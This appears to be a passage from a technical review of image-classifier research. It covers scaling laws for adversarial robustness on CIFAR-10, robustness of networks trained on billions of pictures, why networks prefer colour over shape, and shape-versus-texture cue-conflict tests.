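Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of data, network size and picture quality separately. They did 238 training runs on CIFAR-10, using eight networks of one design, with 6 million to 316 million weights, and seven sets of generated pictures. The training sets held 5 million to 100 million pictures, and with rare exceptions a network saw each picture only once.

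They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures that would be zero for a perfect generator. Their seven sets ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. They varied the quality by using different generators and by running one of them with fewer steps per picture.

The main formula they fitted to the results has one term for the network, one for the data and a floor. With the fitted constants, it is

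$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

where *L* is the loss on test pictures (part of it measured under attack), *N* the number of weights, *D* the number of training pictures and *F* the Fréchet distance. More weights shrink the first term and more pictures shrink the second. The third term remains however large the network and the training set become, and it is higher for worse pictures.

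A straight line converts the loss to robust accuracy: 1.2575 − 0.7496 × *L*. For a network with 316 million weights and 100 million pictures from the best generator, the three terms are 0.061, 0.109 and 0.561. They add up to 0.731, which gives an accuracy of 71.0%. The same calculation for other settings shows what each ingredient contributes:

| Weights | Pictures | Fréchet distance | Predicted robust accuracy |
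|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 10 million | 1.65 | 65.3% |
| 316 million | 100 million | 1.65 | 71.0% |
| 316 million | 1 billion | 1.65 | 74.3% |
| 316 million | unlimited | 1.65 | 79.1% |
| 316 million | 100 million | 6.79 | 65.2% |
| 316 million | 100 million | 0 | 74.5% |
| 3.16 billion | 100 million | 1.65 | 72.9% |
| unlimited | unlimited | 0 | 89.8% |

The first tenfold increase in pictures adds 5.7 percentage points of accuracy, and the next adds 3.3. The quality of the pictures matters about as much as their number. Using a generator with a distance of 6.79 lowers accuracy as much as discarding nine tenths of the pictures, and a perfect generator would raise it about as much as having ten times as many. The rows for a billion pictures, 3.16 billion weights, a perfect generator and unlimited resources extrapolate the formula beyond the data Bartoldson and colleagues used to fit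 it.

The formula also helped them train better networks. They calculated that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the number of pictures it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 70.69% for the old record. Another network, trained on 300 million generated pictures and no photographs, reached 71.7%.

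Their best network had 366 million weights and trained on 300 million different generated pictures, many of them more than once, with one real photograph for every seven generated ones. It classified 93.68% of unaltered test pictures correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The formula gives almost the same accuracy under attack for a network of this size and this amount of data, but it assumes a slightly weaker attack, under which accuracy is usually about one point higher.

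All these runs used adversarial training, which changes the network's goal as well as its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used a loss that penalises the network for giving different answers to a picture and its attacked copy. That penalty discourages reliance on non-robust features even if the set of photographs stays the same. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), nearly all networks without adversarial training fell below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. The rise from there to 74% therefore doesn't measure what more data can do. The comparisons within the scaling study are a fairer measure, because the goal was the same in every run.

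The changed goal also makes networks less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel found 41 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks whose designs also had a known accuracy after ordinary training. The adversarially trained versions were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. If adversarial training only filled gaps in the data, there would be no obvious reason for it to make a network worse on ordinary photographs.

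### The predicted ceiling and the human check

The last row of the table shows the highest accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues predict, about 90% for an infinitely large network trained on unlimited perfect pictures. Getting close to it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Their record network took a little over 10²¹. By the formula, the best use of 10³⁰ operations would be to train a network with about 3 trillion weights on 45 trillion pictures, which would give an accuracy of just under 89%.

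The height of the ceiling depends on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a formula that treats picture quality differently, and its floor is 0.52 instead of 0.48. With the same conversion, the ceiling would be about 87%. Both formulas describe one family of networks trained in one way, so a better training method could exceed either ceiling.

To find out why a ceiling should exist, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked pictures. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

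Some attacked pictures clearly looked like a different class to people too. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if two of the four raters named its original class, or if one did so with high confidence. Under this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else, such as a dog instead of a horse. The rest no longer showed a clear object.

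The often-quoted figure of 10% is thus the average human error rate, while the stricter count of invalid pictures is 7.3% of the test set. Only part of the human error is due to the attack. The three raters scored about 25 points higher on the unaltered versions of the same pictures but still got roughly one in nine wrong. Pictures of 32 by 32 pixels can be hard to recognise even without an attack. There were also only three raters, and they worked on the project.

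Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction favours the network, because the raters examined only the pictures it got wrong, so any invalid pictures it got "right" stayed in the count. The correction applies only to this network, since an attack computes new changes for each network.

Invalid pictures become a bigger problem as defences improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. They also found that an attack used in training could turn a picture of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, which adversarial training would still label "horse". Some of the examples added by adversarial training may therefore have the wrong label.

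### The best results in 2026

In April 2026 the network of Bartoldson and colleagues still ranked first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The 75.28% that Bunzel lists as the record belongs to MeanSparse, a modification of the same network that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. The added operation makes gradients misleading, so testers replaced it with a smooth approximation when calculating a stronger attack. Under that attack, robust accuracy dropped to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. The leaderboard's record for this task has therefore not changed since 2024.

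Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100, which has as many training photographs as CIFAR-10 but divides them among 100 classes, leaving 500 per class instead of 5,000. The best CIFAR-100 network used 50 million generated pictures. According to RobustBench, it classifies 75.22% of unaltered pictures correctly and 42.66% under attack. That is an attack success rate of about 43%, compared with 21% for the best CIFAR-10 network. A shortage of examples per class would explain part of the difference, but many of the 100 classes resemble one another, so smaller changes are enough to turn one into another.

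### Networks trained on up to 22 billion pictures

Very large training sets of real pictures have mostly gone into networks without adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 of them, with training sets from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures, on six families of altered ImageNet pictures:

- random shifts of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent circles and similar masks
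- masks built from many small polygons
- objects cut out and placed on black or randomly patterned backgrounds
- noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage
- drawings, paintings, embroidery and other renditions.

None of these attacks used information about the network it was meant to fool. The results therefore say little about imperceptible perturbations.

Zimmerli and colleagues averaged the attack success rate within each family and then across the six. Against the number of training pictures, the averages followed this line:

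$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{pictures})$$

ASR is the attack success rate in per cent. For 1.2 million pictures, the line gives 55.53 − 3.16 × 6.08 = 36.3%, and for 22 billion it gives 55.53 − 3.16 × 10.34 = 22.9%. The rate is about 13 points lower with about 18,000 times as much data, but attacks still succeed more than one time in five.

Even this fall may not be due to the data. People who train on more pictures usually build larger networks as well, and in this sample the correlation between the two was 0.59. Against network size alone, the attack success rate fell by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. A joint fit of both gave

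$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{pictures}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{weights})$$

For networks of equal size, this formula predicts that increasing the training set from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures would lower the attack success rate by only 2 points.

The joint fit probably goes too far in the other direction. The 36 networks also differ in design, training method and source of pictures, and a formula with two variables can credit network size with the effects of all these. Comparisons between networks of the same design avoid part of the problem. Zimmerli and colleagues compared four versions of CLIP, a system that learns to match pictures with their captions, all with 428 million weights:

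| Training pictures | Number | Average ASR | Hue shift | Heaviest circle mask | Drawings and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller set | 400 million | 27.1% | 16.1% | 83.0% | 9.5% |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 2.5 billion | 24.3% | 14.5% | 77.3% | 8.3% |
| DFN, filtered for quality | 2 billion | 24.0% | 10.8% | 87.7% | 9.0% |
| LAION and COYO combined | 2 billion | 18.5% | 11.5% | 69.8% | 6.3% |

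The two MetaCLIP sets come from the same source, and the larger one lowers the average by 2.8 points. That is 3.5 points for a tenfold increase in data, close to the simple line and far above the joint fit's 0.46. Similarly, a copy of BEiTv2, a network with 86 million weights, had an attack success rate of 20.1% when trained on about 14 million labelled pictures, against 25.4% for a copy limited to 1.2 million. More data does seem to help a network of fixed size, by perhaps 3 to 5 points for each tenfold increase. However, the larger BEiTv2 set also had many more classes, which may have contributed to the lower rate.

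The choice of pictures made a larger difference than their number. The averages for the two CLIP sets with 2 billion pictures differ by 5.5 points, about twice the gain from using six times as many MetaCLIP pictures. Training on the DFN set gave good results on changes of hue but worse results than the smallest set on the heaviest masks. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the DFN quality filter had removed photographs of partly hidden objects. If so, the coverage explanation accounts for the poor results on heavy masks, and billions of other pictures did not make up for the missing ones.

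Careful selection of pictures may also explain the success of DINOv2, a family of networks that learned without labels from 142 million curated pictures. The largest has 1.14 billion weights and the lowest attack success rate of all 36 networks, 10.3%. The simple line predicts about 30% from the number of pictures alone, and the joint fit predicts about 20% from the numbers of pictures and weights together. Two SigLIP networks of similar size came close to the DINOv2 network but did no better, despite being trained on 155 times as many pictures from the web.

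Careful selection of the training pictures is a plausible reason, but DINOv2 also has its own training method. The sample contains no DINOv2 network trained on uncurated pictures, so the two effects can't be separated. The broad type of training seems to matter less. Networks trained with captions averaged 27.9%, those without labels 28.4% and those with labels 34.3%, and the groups overlapped widely.

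Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted separate lines to networks trained on web collections and to the rest. In both groups, the attack success rate fell by 4.4 points for each tenfold increase in pictures, a steeper fall than in the line for all networks together. At any given number of pictures, the rate was about 7 points higher on the line for web collections. Because the largest collections are mostly web collections, mixing the two groups hides part of the benefit of more data. Even so, if the lower line continued, reaching a rate of zero would take about 263 trillion pictures.

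More data helped most with drawings and other renditions, and much less with noise, blur and weather effects. Zimmerli and colleagues point out that large collections from the web already contain many drawings and paintings but few artificially damaged photographs. In the comparison of the two copies of BEiTv2, the larger training set cut the attack success rate from 61.1% to 23.9% for objects on one patterned background, and from 77.9% to 49.9% for one type of mask. It did not help with shifts of hue, where the rate was 7.7% with the smaller set and 7.9% with the larger.

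## Why networks choose colour over shape when both predict the label

Extra training pictures cannot stop a network from relying on colour if colour predicts the label in them too. It is hard to tell from ordinary photographs whether networks favour colour, because one cue may predict the class better than another. Researchers therefore train networks on artificial pictures in which every cue predicts the label perfectly, then separate the cues to see which one the networks use. They usually use colour, and most proposed explanations concern how easy colour is to learn.

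### The card-sorting test

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a tool of clinical psychology, measures how well a person can switch from one sorting rule to another. Scimeca and colleagues adapted it to neural networks, and the grid of coloured shapes described earlier is a small version of their design. They used simple shapes on a black background, in pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, and varied four cues: colour, shape, size and orientation. Each cue had three values, numbered 1 to 3 here. The test has three steps:

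1. Train the network on matched pictures only. Every object in class 1 has colour 1, shape 1, size 1 and orientation 1, and classes 2 and 3 follow the same pattern. The object's position varies at random.
2. Show the trained network all 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, of which only three appeared in training.
3. Score the same answers four times, each time treating a different cue's number as the right answer.

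The score for a cue *k* is the average over all the combinations:

$$\text{acc}_k = \frac{1}{81}\sum_{\text{combinations}} \Pr\big[\text{answer} = \text{value of cue } k\big]$$

Suppose that small is size 1, triangle is shape 2 and blue is colour 3. If the network outputs "3" for a small blue triangle in orientation 1, it has classified the image by colour. As in the smaller grid, a network that always classifies by colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues.

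Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers, a 20-layer convolutional network called ResNet20, and a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate to one another. They trained each kind of network from ten random starting points.

Colour scored close to 100% in all three networks. In the fully connected network and the transformer, size, shape and orientation all fell to 33.3%, which is chance. ResNet20's preference for colour was a little weaker, and it made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. The results varied little between random starts, so the preference was not due to particular initial weights, and it was not limited to convolutional networks.

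When the experimenters removed colour from the set of matched cues, size became the dominant cue rather than shape, and the order of the others stayed the same. Removing one shortcut may therefore only lead networks to rely on the next.

The same test on about 33,000 photographs of faces used ethnicity, gender and age as cues, with two values each. All three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. Scimeca and colleagues concluded that networks tend to rely on skin colour, but the test did not separate skin colour from other facial features that vary with ethnicity. None of the three cues could explain the networks' perfect accuracy on matched faces, so the networks were probably also using something nobody had labelled.

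Hermann and Lampinen found a similar order with different pictures and larger networks. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could read each cue from the networks' upper layers, rather than scoring the networks' answers. Colour was easier to read than shape after training on pictures in which both predicted the label, but shape was easier to read than texture when those two were paired.

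### Are colour solutions more common?

When colour and shape both predict the label, many settings of a network's weights fit the training pictures perfectly, and these settings may use different cues. If far more of them use colour than shape, training is more likely to end at one that uses colour. Scimeca and colleagues looked for evidence of this in ResNet20. To get networks that relied on a less commonly used cue, they trained ResNet20 on pictures in which only that cue predicted the label.

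They then moved the weights in random directions and measured how fast the loss on matched pictures rose. The loss rose slowly around the colour network, which therefore lay in a wide, flat region of good solutions, while the orientation network lay in a narrow valley.

In another experiment, they disturbed each network's weights by larger and larger amounts and retrained it on matched pictures. The colour network went back to using colour even after large disturbances, while the other networks switched to colour more often as the disturbances grew. The region of weight settings from which training returns to a cue is called that cue's basin of attraction. They also found a continuous path of weight settings from the colour network to the orientation network, along which every network fitted the matched pictures. These networks used colour until close to the orientation end.

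Colour solutions may be common because colour is simple. As a rough measure of complexity, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn each cue with less than 1% error on its training pictures:

| Cue | Order of preference in ResNet20 | Weights needed to learn it | Order by size of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1,200 | 1 |
| Size | 2 | 4,600 | 3 |
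| Shape | 3 | 17,600 | 2 |
| Orientation | 4 | more than 273,000 | 4 |

The link between simplicity and abundance comes from earlier theoretical work on networks with randomly chosen weights. The probability that such a network computes a particular function *f* has an upper limit:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\,K(f)+b}$$

*K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest description of the function, and *a* and *b* are constants, where *a* is positive. If *a* is 1, every ten bits added to that length lower the limit by a factor of 1,024.

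The evidence fits complexity better than flatness. Ranking the four cues by number of weights gives the same order as the networks' preference, while ranking them by the size of the basin swaps two of the cues, shape and size. On faces, networks preferred gender to age, even though the loss rose more steeply around the gender network than around the age network. But four cues are a small test of either idea. The formula also gives only an upper limit, and it describes weights drawn at random, whereas real training follows the gradient from one setting of the weights to the next.

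### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore the others. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined simplicity precisely for artificial data. Each example is a list of numbers, each number is a feature, and a feature is simpler if fewer cuts along its range separate the two classes. If one class always has positive values and the other negative values, one cut at zero separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands, separating them takes four cuts.

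They proved that the bias occurs in a network with one hidden layer. In the data for this proof, the label *y* is +1 or −1. An example's first number takes the values +1 and −1 and separates the classes with one cut. Its second number is 0 in one class and either −1 or +1 in the other, so separating the classes takes two cuts. The remaining *d* − 2 numbers are noise. After a fixed number of training steps, the network makes almost no errors, and the weights from the first two numbers to each of its *k* hidden units have the following sizes:

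$$|w_1| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_2| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right)$$

The first weight is therefore larger by a factor of at least about √*d*, or about 100 with 10,000 numbers per example, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second number would have been enough for perfect accuracy, but its weights hardly move from their starting values.

The reason is clearest when −1 and +1 are equally common in the second number, because its average is then zero in both classes. Early in training, raising its weight helps with the examples that have +1 and hurts with those that have −1, so the effects cancel and the gradient is close to zero. The effects of raising the first number's weight don't cancel, and by the time that number has separated the classes, very little loss is left for the second number to reduce.

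Experiments on deeper networks gave the same result. Shah and colleagues trained several kinds of network on lists with one simple number and many five-band numbers. When they shuffled the five-band numbers among the test examples, breaking their link to the label, the networks still separated the classes perfectly, even with 249 five-band numbers and only one simple one. The networks could learn the harder five-band numbers, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing.

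Networks can rely on a simple cue even when it predicts the label less well than more complex ones. In another dataset, the simple number could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the other numbers, now with seven bands, could give 100%. Fully connected networks relied only on the simple number and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples. Simplicity bias lowered their accuracy even without an attack or a change of conditions.

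To test the idea on pictures, the researchers placed a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Replacing the photograph with one from the other class did not change their answers. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

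The networks may still have learned something about the photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the same task and ranks the components of a trained network by importance. When the analysis was restricted to the top-ranked components, networks generally responded to the photograph. This seems to conflict with the finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that retraining the last layer recovered the photograph cue poorly. Even so, an ordinarily trained network's answers depend on the digit.

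*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to a much wider range of data. The numbers need only vary independently within each class, and exactly one of them must separate the classes with a single cut. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and training that converges. In experiments on real photographs from a small subset of ImageNet and from the waterbird dataset, networks depended on a small part of the information in each picture, although another network could classify the pictures accurately from the rest. The experiments did not show that this small part was colour.

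### From simplicity bias to adversarial examples

Shah and colleagues argued that simplicity bias could also make networks vulnerable to small attacks. Suppose that 49 cues each predict the label and that reversing any one of them takes a change of size 1. If a network relies on a single cue, an attacker can defeat it with a change of size 1. If the network takes a majority vote of all 49 cues, the attacker has to reverse 25 of them. The combined size of the changes is the square root of the sum of their squares, so this attack has size √25 = 5.

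They tested the argument by calculating one change that would make a network answer wrongly when added to every input. For a network trained on the pairs of digits and photographs, 99.3% of the change fell on the digit, as the argument predicts. On the lists of numbers, three different kinds of network were vulnerable to almost the same change. Simplicity bias could therefore help explain why an attack calculated on one network often works on another.

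Common remedies did not remove the bias toward simple features. Adversarial training made fully connected networks somewhat more robust on the artificial data because they combined several simple features, but they still did not use the complex ones. Combining the answers of several separately trained networks had a similar effect.

However, a simple cue can be hard to reverse. Turning a red object green, for instance, takes a much larger change than imperceptible attacks are usually allowed to make, so a network that relied only on that colour difference would withstand them. Simplicity bias makes a network vulnerable to imperceptible attacks only when the simple cue also has a small margin, meaning that a small change can reverse it. The digit experiment shows that attacks concentrate on the cue a network uses, but it does not show that imperceptible attacks on ordinary photographs exploit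 simple cues.

### The head start of colour

Networks may also favour colour because they can use it before any training. Hermann and Lampinen applied their linear classifier to AlexNet and ResNet-50 with random weights. It could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and from ResNet-50. Shape was harder to decode and texture harder still, the same order as the networks' preference after training. The last layer of a network can therefore start using colour at once, while shape requires changes in earlier layers. Once colour has lowered the loss, the gradient that would produce those changes becomes weak.

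Hermann and Lampinen also measured how much less accurate an easy cue could be than a hard one while a network still relied on it more. They used lists of zeros and ones instead of pictures. The easy cue could be calculated with a single weighted sum. The hard cue depended on whether certain entries differed from one another, which no single weighted sum can detect. The hard cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, but a five-layer network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue agreed only 80% of the time.

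Li and colleagues attribute colour's head start to variance, which is how much pictures differ from their average. Changing an object's colour greatly alters many pixel values. In a simple network, the patterns that vary most across the training pictures produce the largest early changes in the output, so the network learns them fastest.

They tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9. In each class, 90% of the digits had the usual colour, red for one class and green for the other. The share of the variance that comes from colour is

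$$\frac{\sum_c N_c\,\|\mu_c-\mu\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i-\mu\|^2}$$

where *μ* is the average of all the pictures, *μ_c* the average of the *N_c* pictures with colour *c*, and *x_i* a single picture. Colour accounted for 25.43% of the variance, and the same formula applied to the two digit classes gave 16.61%.

The difference between colour and digit shape is much larger than these two figures suggest, because the digit classes also differ in colour. One class is 90% red and the other 10% red, so the colour difference between their averages is 0.8 times that between pure red and pure green. Even if the digits had no shapes, the digit classes would account for about 0.8² × 25.43% = 16.3% of the variance, and the shapes add less than one percentage point to this.

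The variance account also covers cases without colour. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, used black-and-white pictures with two cues, each made of 27 pixels. One cue was a scatter of dots, spread evenly or gathered in the centre or a corner, depending on the class. The other was three symbols at random positions, with the numbers of plus signs and crosses depending on the class.

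A fully connected network trained on both cues scored 96% on pictures with only the dots and 33%, no better than guessing, on pictures with only the symbols. Both cues used the same number of pixels, so pixel count cannot explain the difference. The dots' positions differed between classes, which changed each class's average picture, while the randomly placed symbols barely affected it. The symbols were also much harder to learn. A network trained on them alone needed about 849 passes through the training set, compared with 95 for one trained on the dots alone.

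In these pictures, colour adds more variance than shape, can be read earlier and is less complex, so all three explanations predict that networks will choose it. The pictures therefore cannot show which factor matters most. Separating the explanations would take pictures in which no feature comes first on all three measures, such as ones with colours that are easy to name but so pale that they add little variance.

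### When another cue can take over

Colour has no lasting advantage if it predicts the label less well than shape and there is enough data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts the labels badly:

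$$\text{total length} = L(p) + N \times (\text{average cost per label})$$

*L*(*p*) is the length of the rule *p*, and *N* is the number of training pictures. Suppose the colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs another 0.5 bits per label, while the shape rule takes 1,000 bits and needs another 0.2 bits per label. With 1,000 pictures, the total is 600 bits for colour and 1,200 for shape. The totals are equal at 900 / 0.3 = 3,000 pictures, and with more pictures than that, the shape rule has the smaller total.

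Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits. They first trained networks on one cue at a time to estimate the length and cost of each rule, counting a rule as short if a network could learn it from few examples. They then trained networks on all the cues together using training sets of different sizes, and recorded when the dominant cue changed. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. As predicted, networks abandoned colour sooner when it was a less reliable guide to the label.

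The card-sorting test is a special case because every cue predicts the label perfectly. Whichever cue is used, no extra information is needed to specify each label, so only the length of the rule matters. More matched pictures would therefore never make shape the better choice.

More data can even make a network rely less on the intended cue. In another version of the task, each picture had a small watermark in its last column of pixels. The watermarks were harder to learn than the digits because they had many different patterns, but together with colour they predicted the label better. Networks relied most on the digit when the training set was of intermediate size, and switched to the shortcut of colour plus watermark when they had more data.

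Even a modest number of exceptions can change what a network learns. Wolnitza and Dellen gave 23% of their training pictures dots that pointed to the wrong class. The network then learned both cues and scored 85% on symbols alone and 77% on dots alone.

Li and colleagues found that smaller training batches reduced the bias towards colour, while random noise added to the pixels increased it. The network eventually relied more on the digit than on colour, but in their experiment predicting from colour alone left errors that learning the digit could reduce.

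### Order in training

With ordinary photographs too, the cue that dominates early in training may become less dominant later. *Shape or Texture* (2021) tracked ResNet-50 through 90 training passes over ImageNet. The network's internal signals responded strongly to texture at first and then shifted towards shape, although the number of shape-related signals increased only slightly.

Changing a network's early training input can also change which cue it relies on. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* found this in the four-shape experiment described earlier, where the misleading cue was texture, not colour. In a related experiment with grey textures, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the outputs of fixed networks. Accuracy on pictures where shape and texture conflicted was 81.4% when the texture matched the label no more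 often than chance and 2.6% when it always did. The effect therefore does not depend on colour, but these results do not show that the same early training would stop a network from using colour.

Lowering picture quality did not have the same effect as randomising textures. Similar classifiers trained on degraded pictures of digits whose texture still matched the label classified only 3.8% of pictures correctly when texture and shape conflicted. Their accuracy on these pictures depended on how reliably texture had predicted the label during training.

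The benefit of early training that discourages a shortcut can also disappear quickly if the shortcut returns later. In a further experiment, the researchers laid artificial textures over CIFAR-10 photographs and trained two convolutional networks. After early training with textures that matched the label only 10% of the time, the networks correctly classified 30.5% of pictures whose texture conflicted with the label. One pass through pictures with reliably matching textures cut this to 4.7%, and after 48 passes it was zero.

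### How far the results reach

The card-sorting pictures contain a few pure colours that almost any network can tell apart, as the figure of 1,200 weights shows. But objects in photographs have many shades, which change with lighting and shadow. An experimenter could make colour the harder cue by choosing three similar reds and three very different shapes.

Whether networks prefer shape or texture depends on the choice of pictures. Networks preferred shape in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments but texture in the four-shape experiment, even though shape defined the label. The finding that networks choose colour before shape therefore applies to particular colours and shapes. Equal-cue tests would have to vary how distinct the colours are before anyone could treat it as a general rule.

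Perfect matching is also rare outside the laboratory. It gives the simplest cue the greatest possible advantage because no training picture can reveal a mistake. Many of the networks were small and trained from scratch. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network already trained on varied pictures would need less new data to learn a complex cue, because it would have learned part of what that cue requires.

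*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that a test with conflicting cues measures which cue controls the network's answer, but not how much the network uses each cue when the cues agree.

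## Which cues decide the classification of ordinary photographs

Networks' preference for colour in artificial pictures may not carry over to photographs, where colour predicts some classes well and others poorly. Researchers have tested which cues matter to networks trained on photographs in two ways, with different results. When an image has the shape of one class and the texture of another, ImageNet networks mostly classify it by texture. When researchers remove one cue at a time, a standard network's accuracy falls most without local shape (the contours of an object's parts) and least without colour.

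### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tried showing networks silhouettes and edge drawings, which have little or no texture. The networks recognised far fewer of them than people did. But the networks had never seen such pictures in training, so the unfamiliar style could have caused the errors. The researchers therefore made pictures that look more like photographs but have conflicting cues:

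1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per class. An animal's texture was its skin or fur, and a man-made object's was usually a crowd of similar objects, such as dozens of bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four of their test networks classified correctly.
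2. They combined the two kinds of picture by style transfer, a technique that keeps the layout of one picture and gives it the surface statistics of another. One result was a cat with the skin of an elephant.
3. They made five pictures for every pairing of a shape class with a texture class, 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280 in all. Their analysis left out the 80 pictures in which both cues came from the same class.

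Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape, counting only answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

Suppose a network classifies the remaining 1,200 pictures and assigns 150 to the shape's class, 450 to the texture's class and 600 to another class. Its shape bias is 150 / (150 + 450) = 25%. The 600 other answers do not affect this figure.

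Ten people took the same test. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise, and participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Ten other people, told to ignore shape and click on the texture, still chose shape much of the time.

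Geirhos and colleagues attributed the networks' preference for texture to the training data. A network that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels cannot use an object's overall shape. Yet the correct class was among such a network's five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Small patches are enough for most photographs, which fits the explanation that networks learn texture as a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues also found that a ResNet-50 came to prefer shape after training on pictures with misleading textures, which supports this explanation.

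Their work gave little support to the idea that colour is the main cue. Both people and networks recognised greyscale versions of the 160 objects about as well as the originals. The conflict test did not separate colour from texture, because style transfer also copies the colours of the texture picture, so a network that classifies a grey, wrinkled cat as an elephant may be responding to the wrinkles, the grey or both.

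### Faults in the cue-conflict pictures

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) identified three faults in the test. The texture cue also contains colour and pieces of shape, such as the outlines of the bottles in a bottle texture. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so it fills more of the picture than the shape does. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

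Other researchers have tested two of these objections. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture from the background and left the object unchanged. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks, although the networks themselves had not changed. The increase was as large as the one the team found from training networks on stylised pictures.

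Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict pictures. They named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures. People may therefore strongly prefer shape partly because they cannot identify some of the textures. When a set of ImageNet networks could choose any of the 1,000 classes, their top answer matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. About three quarters of the answers matched neither cue, so shape bias describes only the remaining quarter.

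The formula also does not reflect overall accuracy. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. A network's shape bias can also rise only because the network has become worse at recognising texture.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance instead of preference. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 broad classes and altered each one in four ways:

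- **Overall shape:** they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which were about 75 pixels wide.
- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose pieces were about 37 pixels wide.
- **Texture:** they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fur or grain but leaves strong edges fairly sharp.
- **Colour:** they converted the picture to greyscale.

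Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and each person saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from an alphabetical list of class names instead of icons, and could also answer "not clear". For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes within each broad class, such as all the breeds of dog, and counted an answer as correct only if the total for the right class exceeded 0.5.

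The table shows the share of original accuracy that remained after each change. "Modern training" means training for longer and on many more kinds of altered pictures. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network, MobileNetV3 is a small one designed for phones, and the version of CLIP used here is a vision transformer.

| | Without overall shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
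|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
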